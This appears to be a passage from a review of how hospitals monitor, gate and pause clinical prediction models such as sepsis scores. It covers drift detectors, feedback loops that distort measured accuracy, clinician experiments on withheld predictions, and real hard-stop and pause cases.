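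Some hospitals may prefer a fixed limit on how far accuracy can fall. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, which describes models for cancer patients, lets a model stay in use only while its AUC is within 0.10 of the validated figure, overall and in each patient group. This rule is easy to explain, but applying it requires many cases. At the Boston rate of sepsis, 1,000 hospital stays include about 33 cases, which gives an AUC of 0.86 a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. In a group that makes up a tenth of patients, a fall of 0.10 would be indistinguishable from chance.

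### False alarms and the length of the window

A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Testing 20 inputs separately would produce about one false alarm a day. Dividing the 5% by the number of inputs, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day at 5% or less, but makes real changes harder to detect.

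Monitoring programs often use a rolling window, such as the last 14 days. Windows from consecutive days share 13 of their 14 days, so false alarms tend to come in runs. An engineer may take alarms on five consecutive days as strong confirmation, even though they are based mostly on the same data.

A longer window distinguishes real changes from chance more reliably but responds more slowly. Suppose a ward group has 100 patients a day, of whom 9% normally have an alert. By chance, that share will usually vary by up to 6 percentage points in a one-day window but only 1.5 in a 14-day one. The one-day window would show a jump to 21% the next morning. A rise to 11% would usually be indistinguishable from chance in that window, but the 14-day window would probably reveal it after about 11 days, when enough of the older data had dropped out. Running both is sensible if the hospital counts them as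 two tests when it sets the false-alarm rate.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested whether a detector that needs no outcome data could find changes in the data that harm a model. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The model, a neural network with 91 inputs, predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

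The detector ran data from the reference patients and the recent patients through a network trained on the reference data, then used MMD to compare the two sets of predictions. Comparing predictions is easier than comparing all 91 inputs, and it ignores changes that don't affect the output. The team chose this combination because it was the best at detecting changes they had deliberately made to the data, such as adding random noise and swapping inputs.

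The shift test detected changes between hospitals, between age groups and between patients admitted from different places. It found a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to teaching hospitals, but not the reverse. At one hospital it detected changes in how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) doctors ordered, one in 2015 and the other in 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which came first. It detected nothing when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a 14-day rolling window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

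The stored outcomes showed that some of these changes did worsen the model's performance. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. These large losses came from ordinary changes in test ordering, and a hospital-wide average could easily hide them. A detector can only look for such patterns in groups that the record identifies. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the attributes that matter are often unmeasured.

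The detector would miss the effect of a new treatment that halved the death rate among patients with the same test results, because the model's predictions would not change. It also doesn't measure harm, so in live use someone would still have to investigate each alarm. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate for the rolling window, which a hospital would most need to know before letting the detector pause a model.

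Subasri and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to retrain the model. With the best settings, the model could be updated every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data if a test on 1,000 admissions gave a p-value below 0.01. Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The reported gain in AUC over an unchanged model during the pandemic was 0.44, which is hard to believe. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, close to guessing, but the same study reports 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. A gain of about 0.04, the amount added by training on all seven hospitals, would be more plausible.

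Even if the figure is correct, it might be optimistic, because the team seems to have tuned the settings on the same months it used to measure the gain. The team also filled some gaps in the records with later results, which a live model would not have. The finding that retraining helps is credible, but a hospital shouldn't count on it to recover most of the performance lost when the data shift. The study also didn't test pausing the model, which kept running until its replacement was ready.

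### AEGIS and its separate alarm

After a model is retrained, a hospital has to judge both the new version and the one still producing scores on the wards. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) describes software that makes one of four decisions about the new version and separately decides whether to raise an alarm about the version in use. A preprint that Afdideh and colleagues posted in March sets out the conditions for these decisions, and the table adds the limits from their sepsis test.

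| Output | Concerns | Condition | Limit in the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | New version | Any safety measure below its minimum | Sensitivity under 0.65 |
| Clinical review | New version | Barely above the minimum, or clearly worse than the reference version | Sensitivity under 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the original 0.723 |
| Conditional approval | New version | Minor drift, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
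| Approve | New version | Passes the checks above | – |
| Alarm | Version in use | Poor results on new data, or major drift | Drift score above 0.90 |

The software goes through the list in order and stops at the first decision that applies. The worst combination is a rejection with an alarm, because the version in use is at risk and has no safe replacement. AEGIS escalates this case to people, and it is the clearest reason for a hospital to pause the model.

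In the sepsis test, the team retrained the model in 11 rounds using public intensive care records. The first six rounds used data from one hospital, and the software approved all six versions. The team then introduced problems. Data from a second hospital led to a conditional approval. A contaminated training set lowered sensitivity to 0.702, which led to a clinical review. Distorting the inputs of 100 patients set off the alarm, but the software still approved the new version. Corrupting 25,000 records cut sensitivity to 0.428, and the software rejected the new version and raised the alarm.

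Afdideh and colleagues designed each disturbance to produce a particular decision. They caution that the results therefore verify the decision logic but do not show that AEGIS can detect real, unplanned drift.

The logic has some odd results. The version approved alongside the alarm had a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than the 0.702 that had just led to a review. According to the paper, a simpler configuration without the separate alarm would have sent the approved version to review too. But the approval was based on a fixed benchmark of older patients, which provides no evidence that the new version can handle the distorted data. With these limits, a drift score of 0.80 also appears to trigger neither a conditional approval nor an alarm.

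Another test used real differences between the two hospitals. For each of 34 inputs, the software compares the old and new distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The drift score appears to be the share of inputs with a significant difference, since the 0.412 that led to conditional approval equals 14/34.

| Patients in the batch | Average score, same hospital | Average score, other hospital | Batches from the other hospital flagged at 0.30 |
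|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 100% |

There were no false alarms in 100 batches from the same hospital at any batch size, although a true rate of 3% could produce the same result. The other hospital's score rises with batch size even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, so a limit of 0.30 is meaningful only for a fixed number of patients. A unit with 100 patients a week would wait five weeks for a reliable signal. It could instead set a lower limit for small batches, since even with 100 patients, every batch from the other hospital scored higher than every batch from the same one.

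In the brain-tumour test, which had no planted errors, a model outlined tumours on scans from 2,601 patients, some before surgery and some after treatment. The team scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Of 12 new versions of the model, the software rejected seven and approved five, and it raised three alarms. It rejected the last five because they scored below an earlier approved version (0.742), although all were above the safety minimum of 0.676. Comparing new versions with an earlier one is useful protection against a model that gets slightly worse with every update.

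The alarms are less convincing. The rule raised an alarm whenever the score on new data was lower than in the previous round, and it used the new version's scores instead of those of the version in use. The three falls were 0.003, 0.023 and 0.010. Each batch had about 200 patients and scores varied widely between them, so chance alone could explain all three.

### When a good model looks worse

The detectors for outcomes share a deeper problem. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the correct alert appears in the record as a false one.

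In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used a simulation, first presented in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), to measure how far a model's AUC can fall when treatment prevents the outcomes it predicts. They took a published model with an AUC of 0.86 and left it unchanged. They then altered the records as though clinicians had treated more of the patients with alerts and the treatment had prevented more of the outcomes. At the extreme, where every alert led to treatment and every treatment worked, the measured AUC was 0.24, which is worse than chance, because the patients at highest risk had become the least likely to have the outcome. No hospital will reach that extreme, but smaller distortions could still lead people to pause a model that is saving lives.

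Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an alert. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The alerts lead to 40 extra treatments, which prevent 20 of the 40 cases among patients with an alert.

| | Without the model's effect | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
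| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Patients without an alert who stay well | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The last row does not change, and Ansari and colleagues prove that it never does as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. Deterioration among patients without an alert is therefore the safest outcome measure to watch, though it will also rise if the illness becomes more common.

To correct the other measures, they estimate the model's effect on the outcome rate, which is −2 percentage points here (from 6% to 4%). Then

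true positive predictive value = recorded value − (effect ÷ share of patients with an alert)

which gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, as it should. The hospital can't observe the effect directly. It has to work it out from how many more patients received treatment after the launch and how much the treatment helps them. In the example, treatment rose by 4 percentage points and prevented the outcome in half of the extra patients. If the hospital overestimated that benefit by 10 points, the corrected value would be 44% instead of 40%.

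The correction recovered the true figures in simulations with a million patients, where its assumptions held. In a hospital, doctors treat the patients who worry them most, so the benefit of treatment is hard to estimate. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, which rules out a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the best remedy statistically is to withhold the output from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy in them. Like Ansari and colleagues, they question whether this is ethical once staff rely on the model. It would also be slow. At the Boston rate of sepsis, a hospital that withheld scores from 5% of patients would need 20,000 stays to collect 33 sepsis cases in that group.

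Several proposals build treatment into the calculation. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts control charts to patients whose care depends on the prediction and tests them on records of nausea after surgery. Ansari and colleagues object that charts of this kind detect a change without measuring its size, and that one of them became less effective in simulations as clinicians' trust in the model grew. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* favours models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. This solution is more thorough, but it requires building a different model, ideally from randomised trials. Adding treatment to an ordinary model as another input can backfire. Ansari and colleagues explain that treated patients are usually sicker, so the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

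A model can also do harm while remaining accurate, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes. If the model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death confirms the prediction. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal this harm, so hospitals also need to track what doctors do and what happens to patients.

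### From signal to decision

The same PSI can occur when a hospital should act and when it should leave the model alone. In the earlier example, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%, which gives a PSI of 0.12 whether or not the extra alerts are correct. Suppose that 14.5% of alerts were correct before the rise, as in the Boston data. If sepsis increased in proportion, 14.5% are still correct, and the hospital should leave the model alone because it is working properly during a busy period. If none of the extra alerts are correct, the figure falls to 6.2%. The hospital should then act, because under the illustrative weights used earlier for the clinic rule, an alert is worth showing only if it has at least a 10% chance of being correct.

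A pause also withholds correct alerts. At the Boston rates, for every 1,000 stays during a pause, about 120 patients would be spared a false alert and about 20 with sepsis would miss a correct one. Staff would find some of those 20 anyway, but probably not all of them as early.

The limits in the table are illustrative. The scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls for more guidance on how to carry out such monitoring.

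| Signal | Check first | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| An input changes, but scores and alerts do not | New test, code, ward or patient group | Investigate and leave the model running |
| Alerts rise or fall by half within a week | Whether the inputs behind the change are real | Pause if they are wrong; otherwise warn clinicians until outcomes arrive |
| Fewer than 10% of alerts are correct, but higher scores still mean higher risk | Whether treatment explains the fall; results at other thresholds | Raise the threshold |
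| More sepsis than expected among patients without an alert | Whether sepsis has become more common; notes of the missed cases | Warn at once; pause if the model has stopped recognising them |
| Fewer outcomes than predicted among patients with an alert | Whether the alerts led to treatment | Do not pause on this evidence alone |
| Scores no longer separate septic patients from others | Whether there are enough cases to be sure | Pause |

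A fall in alerts deserves the same urgency as a rise, because a failed laboratory feed can make the wards quieter and nobody complains.

Raising the threshold is a good remedy only when the model still ranks patients correctly. It never increases sensitivity, so it can't reduce missed cases. A warning keeps the scores available, but a hospital should give it an end date so that an unresolved problem doesn't become permanent. If the cause is still unknown on that date, whoever has the authority to pause the model should decide again whether to do so, using the outcomes recorded since the warning was issued.

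Before using rules like these, a hospital can test them on several years of its own records, giving the program each outcome only on the date staff would have learned it. The test would show how many days the model would have been off, how many septic patients would have lost an alert and how often anyone could have found a cause.

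## Experiments with clinicians: blocking, warning and abstaining

Researchers who run tests on stored records usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as if the model did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. They registered their plan in advance, posted the results in August 2025 and later revised the paper.

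### Nine patients with respiratory failure

Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. They then chose whether to give each cause's standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

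The model was real and scored each cause from 0 to 100 using the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. Of its 135 predictions for 45 patients, 75% were correct. Always choosing the more common answer would have been correct 68% of the time.

Jabbour and colleagues simulated the gate by using the correct diagnoses to pick out 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong (their average accuracy was 10%). The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%. A hospital can't build a gate this way, because it doesn't know the correct diagnosis when the model runs. But a nearly ideal gate lets researchers study how clinicians react to withholding without the effect of the gate's mistakes.

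All the clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 predictions. Three of the six patients had at least one of these predictions, usually alongside others that were still shown. A clinician in the second group might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and no score for pneumonia.

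The results below concern only the 28 predictions.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

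Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to miss more treatment that patients needed. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Treatment accuracy also remained lower than without AI, though that difference was not statistically significant.

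The comparison of the two randomised groups shows that withholding predictions reduced unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. About nine in ten of these predictions were wrong, so most patients who needed a treatment had a falsely low score for the matching condition. Clinicians missed 41% of needed treatments when they saw the score and 42% when it was hidden. Most patients who did not need the treatment had a falsely high score, and hiding it reduced unnecessary treatment among them from 55% to 41%.

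The results for diagnosis, the preregistered primary outcome, were more favourable to withholding. Accuracy recovered to 62%, almost the same as without AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The study's main evidence against withholding concerns treatment, a secondary outcome. That finding still deserves weight because treatment is what affects the patient, but it needs to be replicated.

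The figures are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% accuracy runs from 40% to 69%. An unnecessary-treatment rate of 41% and a missed-treatment rate of 42% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%, not 55%. This mismatch probably arises because the percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between clinicians and cases.

Another weakness is that clinicians always saw the cases without AI first. If they became tired or hurried, they might have missed more treatments later for reasons unrelated to the gate. Missed treatments did not rise for the other 107 predictions, which counts against this explanation, although correct advice from the model could have hidden such an effect. The comparison between the two randomised groups does not have this problem.

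### Experience with AI

Missed treatments increased mostly among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice. They missed 30% of needed treatments without AI and 43% with predictions withheld. Among the 78 who had used one, the rate rose from 35% to 37%.

This might mean that people learn to treat a missing prediction as missing. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance, because the study was too small to compare subgroups. Only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the group that had predictions withheld. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Most of them used such tools for fewer than half of their patients, and they may never have used a model that withholds its output.

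Results were less consistent by length of training. Seeing wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. When the gate withheld those predictions, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered most of their loss, but physicians recovered only 2 points. Both groups missed treatments about 10 percentage points more often than they did without AI, so seniority alone seems to offer little protection.

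### How accurate the gate would have to be

These results allow a rough estimate of the withholding threshold from the theory section. When the model was mostly right, seeing its predictions raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%, a benefit of 5 points. Mostly wrong predictions lowered it from 62% to 50%, a harm of 12 points. Withholding left it at 55%, which is 7 points worse than having no model. A gate should then withhold a prediction only if its chance of being wrong exceeds

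(5 + 7) / (5 + 12) = 71%

If clinicians had decided as though the model did not exist, the 7-point loss from withholding would be 0 and the threshold would be 29%. The same calculation for diagnosis gives a threshold of 44%, because the loss from withholding was only 1 point there.

A hospital should not adopt any of these thresholds, because they count a missed treatment and an unnecessary one as equally bad, and chance alone could account for the 7 points. They do show how much the effect of withholding predictions depends on how clinicians react. The gate in the experiment was well above all three thresholds because about 90% of the predictions it hid were wrong. A real gate would hide many more correct ones. In the invented example used earlier for the risk–coverage curve, the least confident fifth of predictions had an error rate of 25%, so all three estimates imply that withholding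 them would lower accuracy.

Withholding some predictions did not seem to damage trust in the rest. For the 107 mostly correct predictions, which everyone in both groups saw, treatment accuracy was 83% with a gate and 81% without one.

### Why clinicians may read a missing prediction as reassurance

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. When predictions were withheld, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they did without AI (21% against 28%) and missed more true ones (46% against 39%). We would expect this pattern if the clinicians had become generally less willing to diagnose the condition, though neither change was statistically significant.

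Misunderstanding the message is not a full explanation, because the clinicians had to choose among three meanings of a deferral before seeing any withheld predictions. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not "believe" the patient had the condition and that the clinicians should make their own assessment. They could also return to the instructions at any time. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that passing this check does not prove that clinicians applied what they had learned to each patient, and they propose more thorough training.

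Another possible cause is the other predictions on the screen. A doctor who sees a score of 85 for heart failure has an explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking before considering pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues describe this as availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. If they are right, the effect should be weaker for a lone sepsis score than for a screen with several diagnoses. But many wards show a sepsis score next to a general deterioration score, and a low deterioration score could have the same effect when the sepsis score is missing.

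On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of the cases as 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld. They apparently took the message as a sign of a harder case and still missed more treatments, which does not fit the idea that the message simply reassured them. But the ratings covered whole patients, so a clinician could have found the patient difficult while feeling reassured about one condition.

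Clinicians can also learn over time that a missing score means sepsis is unlikely, if sepsis is as uncommon after a missing score as it was after COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label. Six cases in a survey are too few for them to learn this.

These findings cast doubt on the message proposed earlier for the hypothetical sepsis gate, "Risk unknown: assess as usual", because its content is much the same as that of the message in the experiment. A message such as "No sepsis score: temperature missing. Take temperature and check for signs of infection" might work better because it gives the nurse a task. The experiment did not compare wordings, so a hospital would have to test this.

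The survey also differed from ward work in ways that could affect the results. The median clinician spent about 20 minutes on it, or roughly two minutes per patient, and no patient depended on the answers. On a ward, a doctor can order another test, ask a colleague or come back in an hour, which might correct some of the missed treatments.

### The same question with wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had earlier found that telling people the model had deferred made them more accurate. They recruited 198 members of the public to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images, all of which a model had been too uncertain to classify. The researchers chose the images so that the model's best guess was right for half of them.

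Every participant judged 20 images under each of four conditions, which correspond closely to the modes of a gate. Bondi and colleagues report the first two accuracies below, and the other two are calculated from their averages.

| What people saw | Clinical equivalent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | No model | 58.4% |
| Notice that the model deferred | Blocking mode | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction | No gate | About 56.5% |
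| Notice and prediction | Advisory mode | About 59% |

Adding the notice improved accuracy, and adding the prediction reduced it. Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but could not check this because they did not record the time spent on each image.

Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model tended to do poorly on the same images. When the model was right, most people would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing its answer raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points. People were also more likely to adopt the model's answer when they were unsure of their own. This is discouraging for advisory mode, because a gate warns about uncertain predictions and clinicians will often be uncertain about the same patients.

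The experiment also supports the earlier warning that people's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers had correctly labelled about 96% of images in the dataset used to tune the system, but participants without help correctly labelled only 58.4% of the deferred images. The images chosen for the test were harder than those ordinarily deferred, which exaggerates the gap.

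Several differences between the studies might explain why Bondi's result contrasts with Jabbour's. Bondi's participants answered one question per image and saw either all of the output or none of it, while Jabbour's clinicians considered three diagnoses and saw part of the output. Effort was probably the main limit for Bondi's participants, and the notice showed them which images needed more, whereas a clinician may miss pneumonia because heart failure already explains the symptoms. Bondi and colleagues also mixed all four conditions together, so tiredness could not favour one of them, whereas Jabbour's cases without AI came first.

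Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will carry over to other datasets, tasks or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, although the other effects varied between them. The study by Jabbour and colleagues is more relevant to clinical decisions because its participants were clinicians who treat such patients. Both experiments contradict the assumption that people behave the same after a deferral as they would without a model.

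### Warnings beside the output

In advisory mode, the clinician has to notice the warning, understand it and rely less on the output by the right amount. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how people use a model's predictions, including a test of warnings about unusual cases. In total, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. All received the same predictions, but some could also see the model's formula.

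Most apartments were ordinary, but two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting these errors than people who could not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, which essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

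This result is encouraging for warnings that name a specific problem. "More bathrooms than bedrooms" points to a fact that anyone can verify and that affects the price. The equivalent for a sepsis score would be "Creatinine has tripled: confirm the sample", while "low confidence" gives the nurse nothing to check. But the researchers chose the unusual apartments themselves, so warnings were rare and always justified, whereas a hospital's gate will raise many false alarms.

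In the third experiment, participants who gave their own estimate before seeing the model were better at correcting its errors, even when they could see the formula. They may have noticed the odd layout while forming that estimate. A hospital could ask doctors to record a first impression before opening a one-off prediction, such as the risk of readmission, but doctors couldn't do this for a score that updates every 15 minutes.

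A milder form of advisory mode shows the uncertainty next to the score, for example "26 (likely range 19 to 34)". This is more honest than showing 26 alone, but if the alert threshold is 25, the nurse must work out what to do with a range that crosses it. Bondi and colleagues cite work showing that people can misread uncertainty estimates, and suggest that a simple category may suit users without statistical training. They leave open whether finer detail would help. Jabbour and colleagues mention evidence that people can learn through experience how far to trust a model's stated confidence. That would favour showing the uncertainty to staff who use the same model every day and find out what happened to their patients.

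The volume of warnings limits all of these approaches, as it did at the two Duke hospitals where nurses ignored most alerts from an early-warning score. A nurse with 12 patients, each scored every 15 minutes, receives 48 scores an hour. If the gate attaches a warning to 5% of them, the nurse will see about 29 warnings in a 12-hour shift. At that rate, a nurse might tolerate a small label beside the score but would not tolerate a pop-up that has to be dismissed.

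### The trial of a near-hard stop

The best-known experiment on forceful blocking concerned drug orders. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Doctors had become used to dismissing alerts, so Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania designed a stronger one. It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes it as a "nearly hard stop".

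The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the usual intervention by a pharmacist. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. Alerts rarely change behaviour this much, though this measure does not show whether fewer patients bled.

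The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm. The combination is sometimes justified, as in some patients with HIV. About 300 of the health system's patients were still receiving both drugs each year.

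The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it considered the new alert so obviously effective that giving some clinicians only the usual intervention would be unethical. Without the trial, the hospitals might have introduced the alert for everyone and learned of the delays much later, if at all.

Small pilots can easily miss harm this infrequent. About 2% of the 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group led to a recognised delay. At that rate, a pilot with 50 alerts would have roughly a one-in-three chance of recording no recognised delays.

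Other alerts have also had unwanted effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions one that encouraged surgeons to stop preventive antibiotics sooner after heart operations, and surgical infections then rose. But most of the 69 studies in that review reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit.

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence on hard stops. According to a summary of the review in the trade publication TechTarget, hard stops have an important role, but hospitals need to look carefully for possible harm and involve users throughout the design. In one of the studies, staff accepted the hard stops well, probably because they seldom encountered them.

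### What carries over to a gate

The delays in Strom's trial affected patients whose clinicians had already decided to prescribe. A gate leaves clinicians free to act, so the patients it endangers are those nobody is worried about.

This difference makes the harm from a gate harder to detect. A doctor whose order fails will complain or phone the pharmacy, and the attempted order stays in the record, but a nurse who never received an alert won't know there is anything to report. A hospital that blocks scores should therefore log the hidden scores and check them against later diagnoses, which is the nearest equivalent to the monitoring that revealed the four delays.

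The 57.2% figure does not apply to gating, because it measures how often clinicians gave way to an obstacle, whereas a working gate removes the output every time, whether or not the clinician agrees. An override may still be useful. A hospital could let a doctor open a withheld score after giving a reason, much as Strom's alert allowed an order after certification. That seems sensible when the score was withheld because a blood count is 25 hours old, since the doctor can judge whether the patient has changed since then. It makes no sense when the results belong to someone else, and both experiments on deferral suggest that seeing a wrong prediction can make the decision worse.

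Hard stops and model gates can both lead to workarounds. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* (2023), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce workarounds. If a gate requires a recent temperature, a busy nurse might copy the previous reading to make the score appear. The check would then pass, and the score would be based on an old temperature recorded as new. An unusual number of identical consecutive readings would be a sign of this.

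### Choosing between the modes

The choice between blocking, advisory and silent mode should usually depend first on how reliable the check is. Suppose that a data fault makes 10 of 1,000 scores wrong, and that a check catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the sound scores, or about 50. In blocking mode, the check would hide those 50 sound scores along with the 9 wrong ones. In advisory mode, about 50 of its 59 warnings would be unjustified, and staff would soon ignore them. Such a check belongs in silent mode until the hospital has improved it. Blocking would be reasonable if the check flagged only one sound score for every nine wrong ones.

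Silent mode is the right place to count false flags. But clinicians still see a live model's wrong outputs while the gate is silent, so a check for an obvious danger, such as an adult model scoring a child, should not stay silent for months. Silent mode also can't show how staff will respond to a missing score, which was the main source of trouble in the respiratory failure experiment. A hospital can learn that by introducing blocking on some wards before others and comparing missed cases.

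In that experiment, hiding falsely high scores reduced unnecessary treatment, but hiding falsely low scores did not by itself help patients who needed treatment. A gate that withholds reassuring scores therefore needs to show a message that leads someone to examine the patient.

The choice between withholding a doubtful score and showing it with a warning depends partly on how much time the clinician has. A doctor in a resuscitation room can't stop to weigh the score, which is a reason to withhold it, but that is safe only if the fallback is just as quick. A nurse on a quieter ward who has five minutes to repeat a measurement can make good use of a warning.

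The table is based on judgement as well as these experiments, because none of them compared all three modes in clinical care. In the last column, the gate does not alert clinicians, and they still see the model's output. When the rows favour different modes, a weak fallback or an unreliable check is a good reason not to block.

| Condition | Favours blocking | Favours advisory | Favours silent |
|---|---|---|---|
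| Severity of error | A wrong output could cause serious harm before anyone notices | Harm is limited, or staff can correct the error quickly | Harm is small enough to accept while the hospital collects data |
| Direction of error | Scores are falsely high; or falsely low, and the message prompts an examination | Flagged outputs include correct alerts that staff would otherwise miss | The hospital does not yet know which way the errors go |
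| Quality of the fallback | Staff or a simpler score perform well on the withheld cases | The fallback is weak, and a doubtful score is better than none | Nobody has measured the fallback on these cases |
| Time pressure | Staff have no time to weigh a doubtful score, and the fallback is immediate | Staff have time to check the problem that the warning names | Staff have no time to learn a new display |
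| Warning burden | Staff already receive more warnings than they can read | Warnings are rare, specific and easy to act on | The expected number of flags is unknown or too high |
| Reliability of the check | Most flagged outputs are wrong | A substantial minority are wrong | Few are wrong, or the share is unknown |

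## Observation of gates and pauses in working hospitals

Some hospitals have run gates during real patient care or paused a model altogether, whereas no clinician in the deferral experiments was treating a real patient. The hospitals' reports cover months of care instead of a 20-minute survey. However, most of these hospitals changed several things at once, and few kept a comparison group.

### The Michigan pause

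The University of Michigan's hospital used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which sent an alert at a score of 6 or more. During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses there reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, head of the hospital's committee on clinical AI (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The published accounts attribute the decision to the nurses' reports and mention no statistical test.

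Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
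| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

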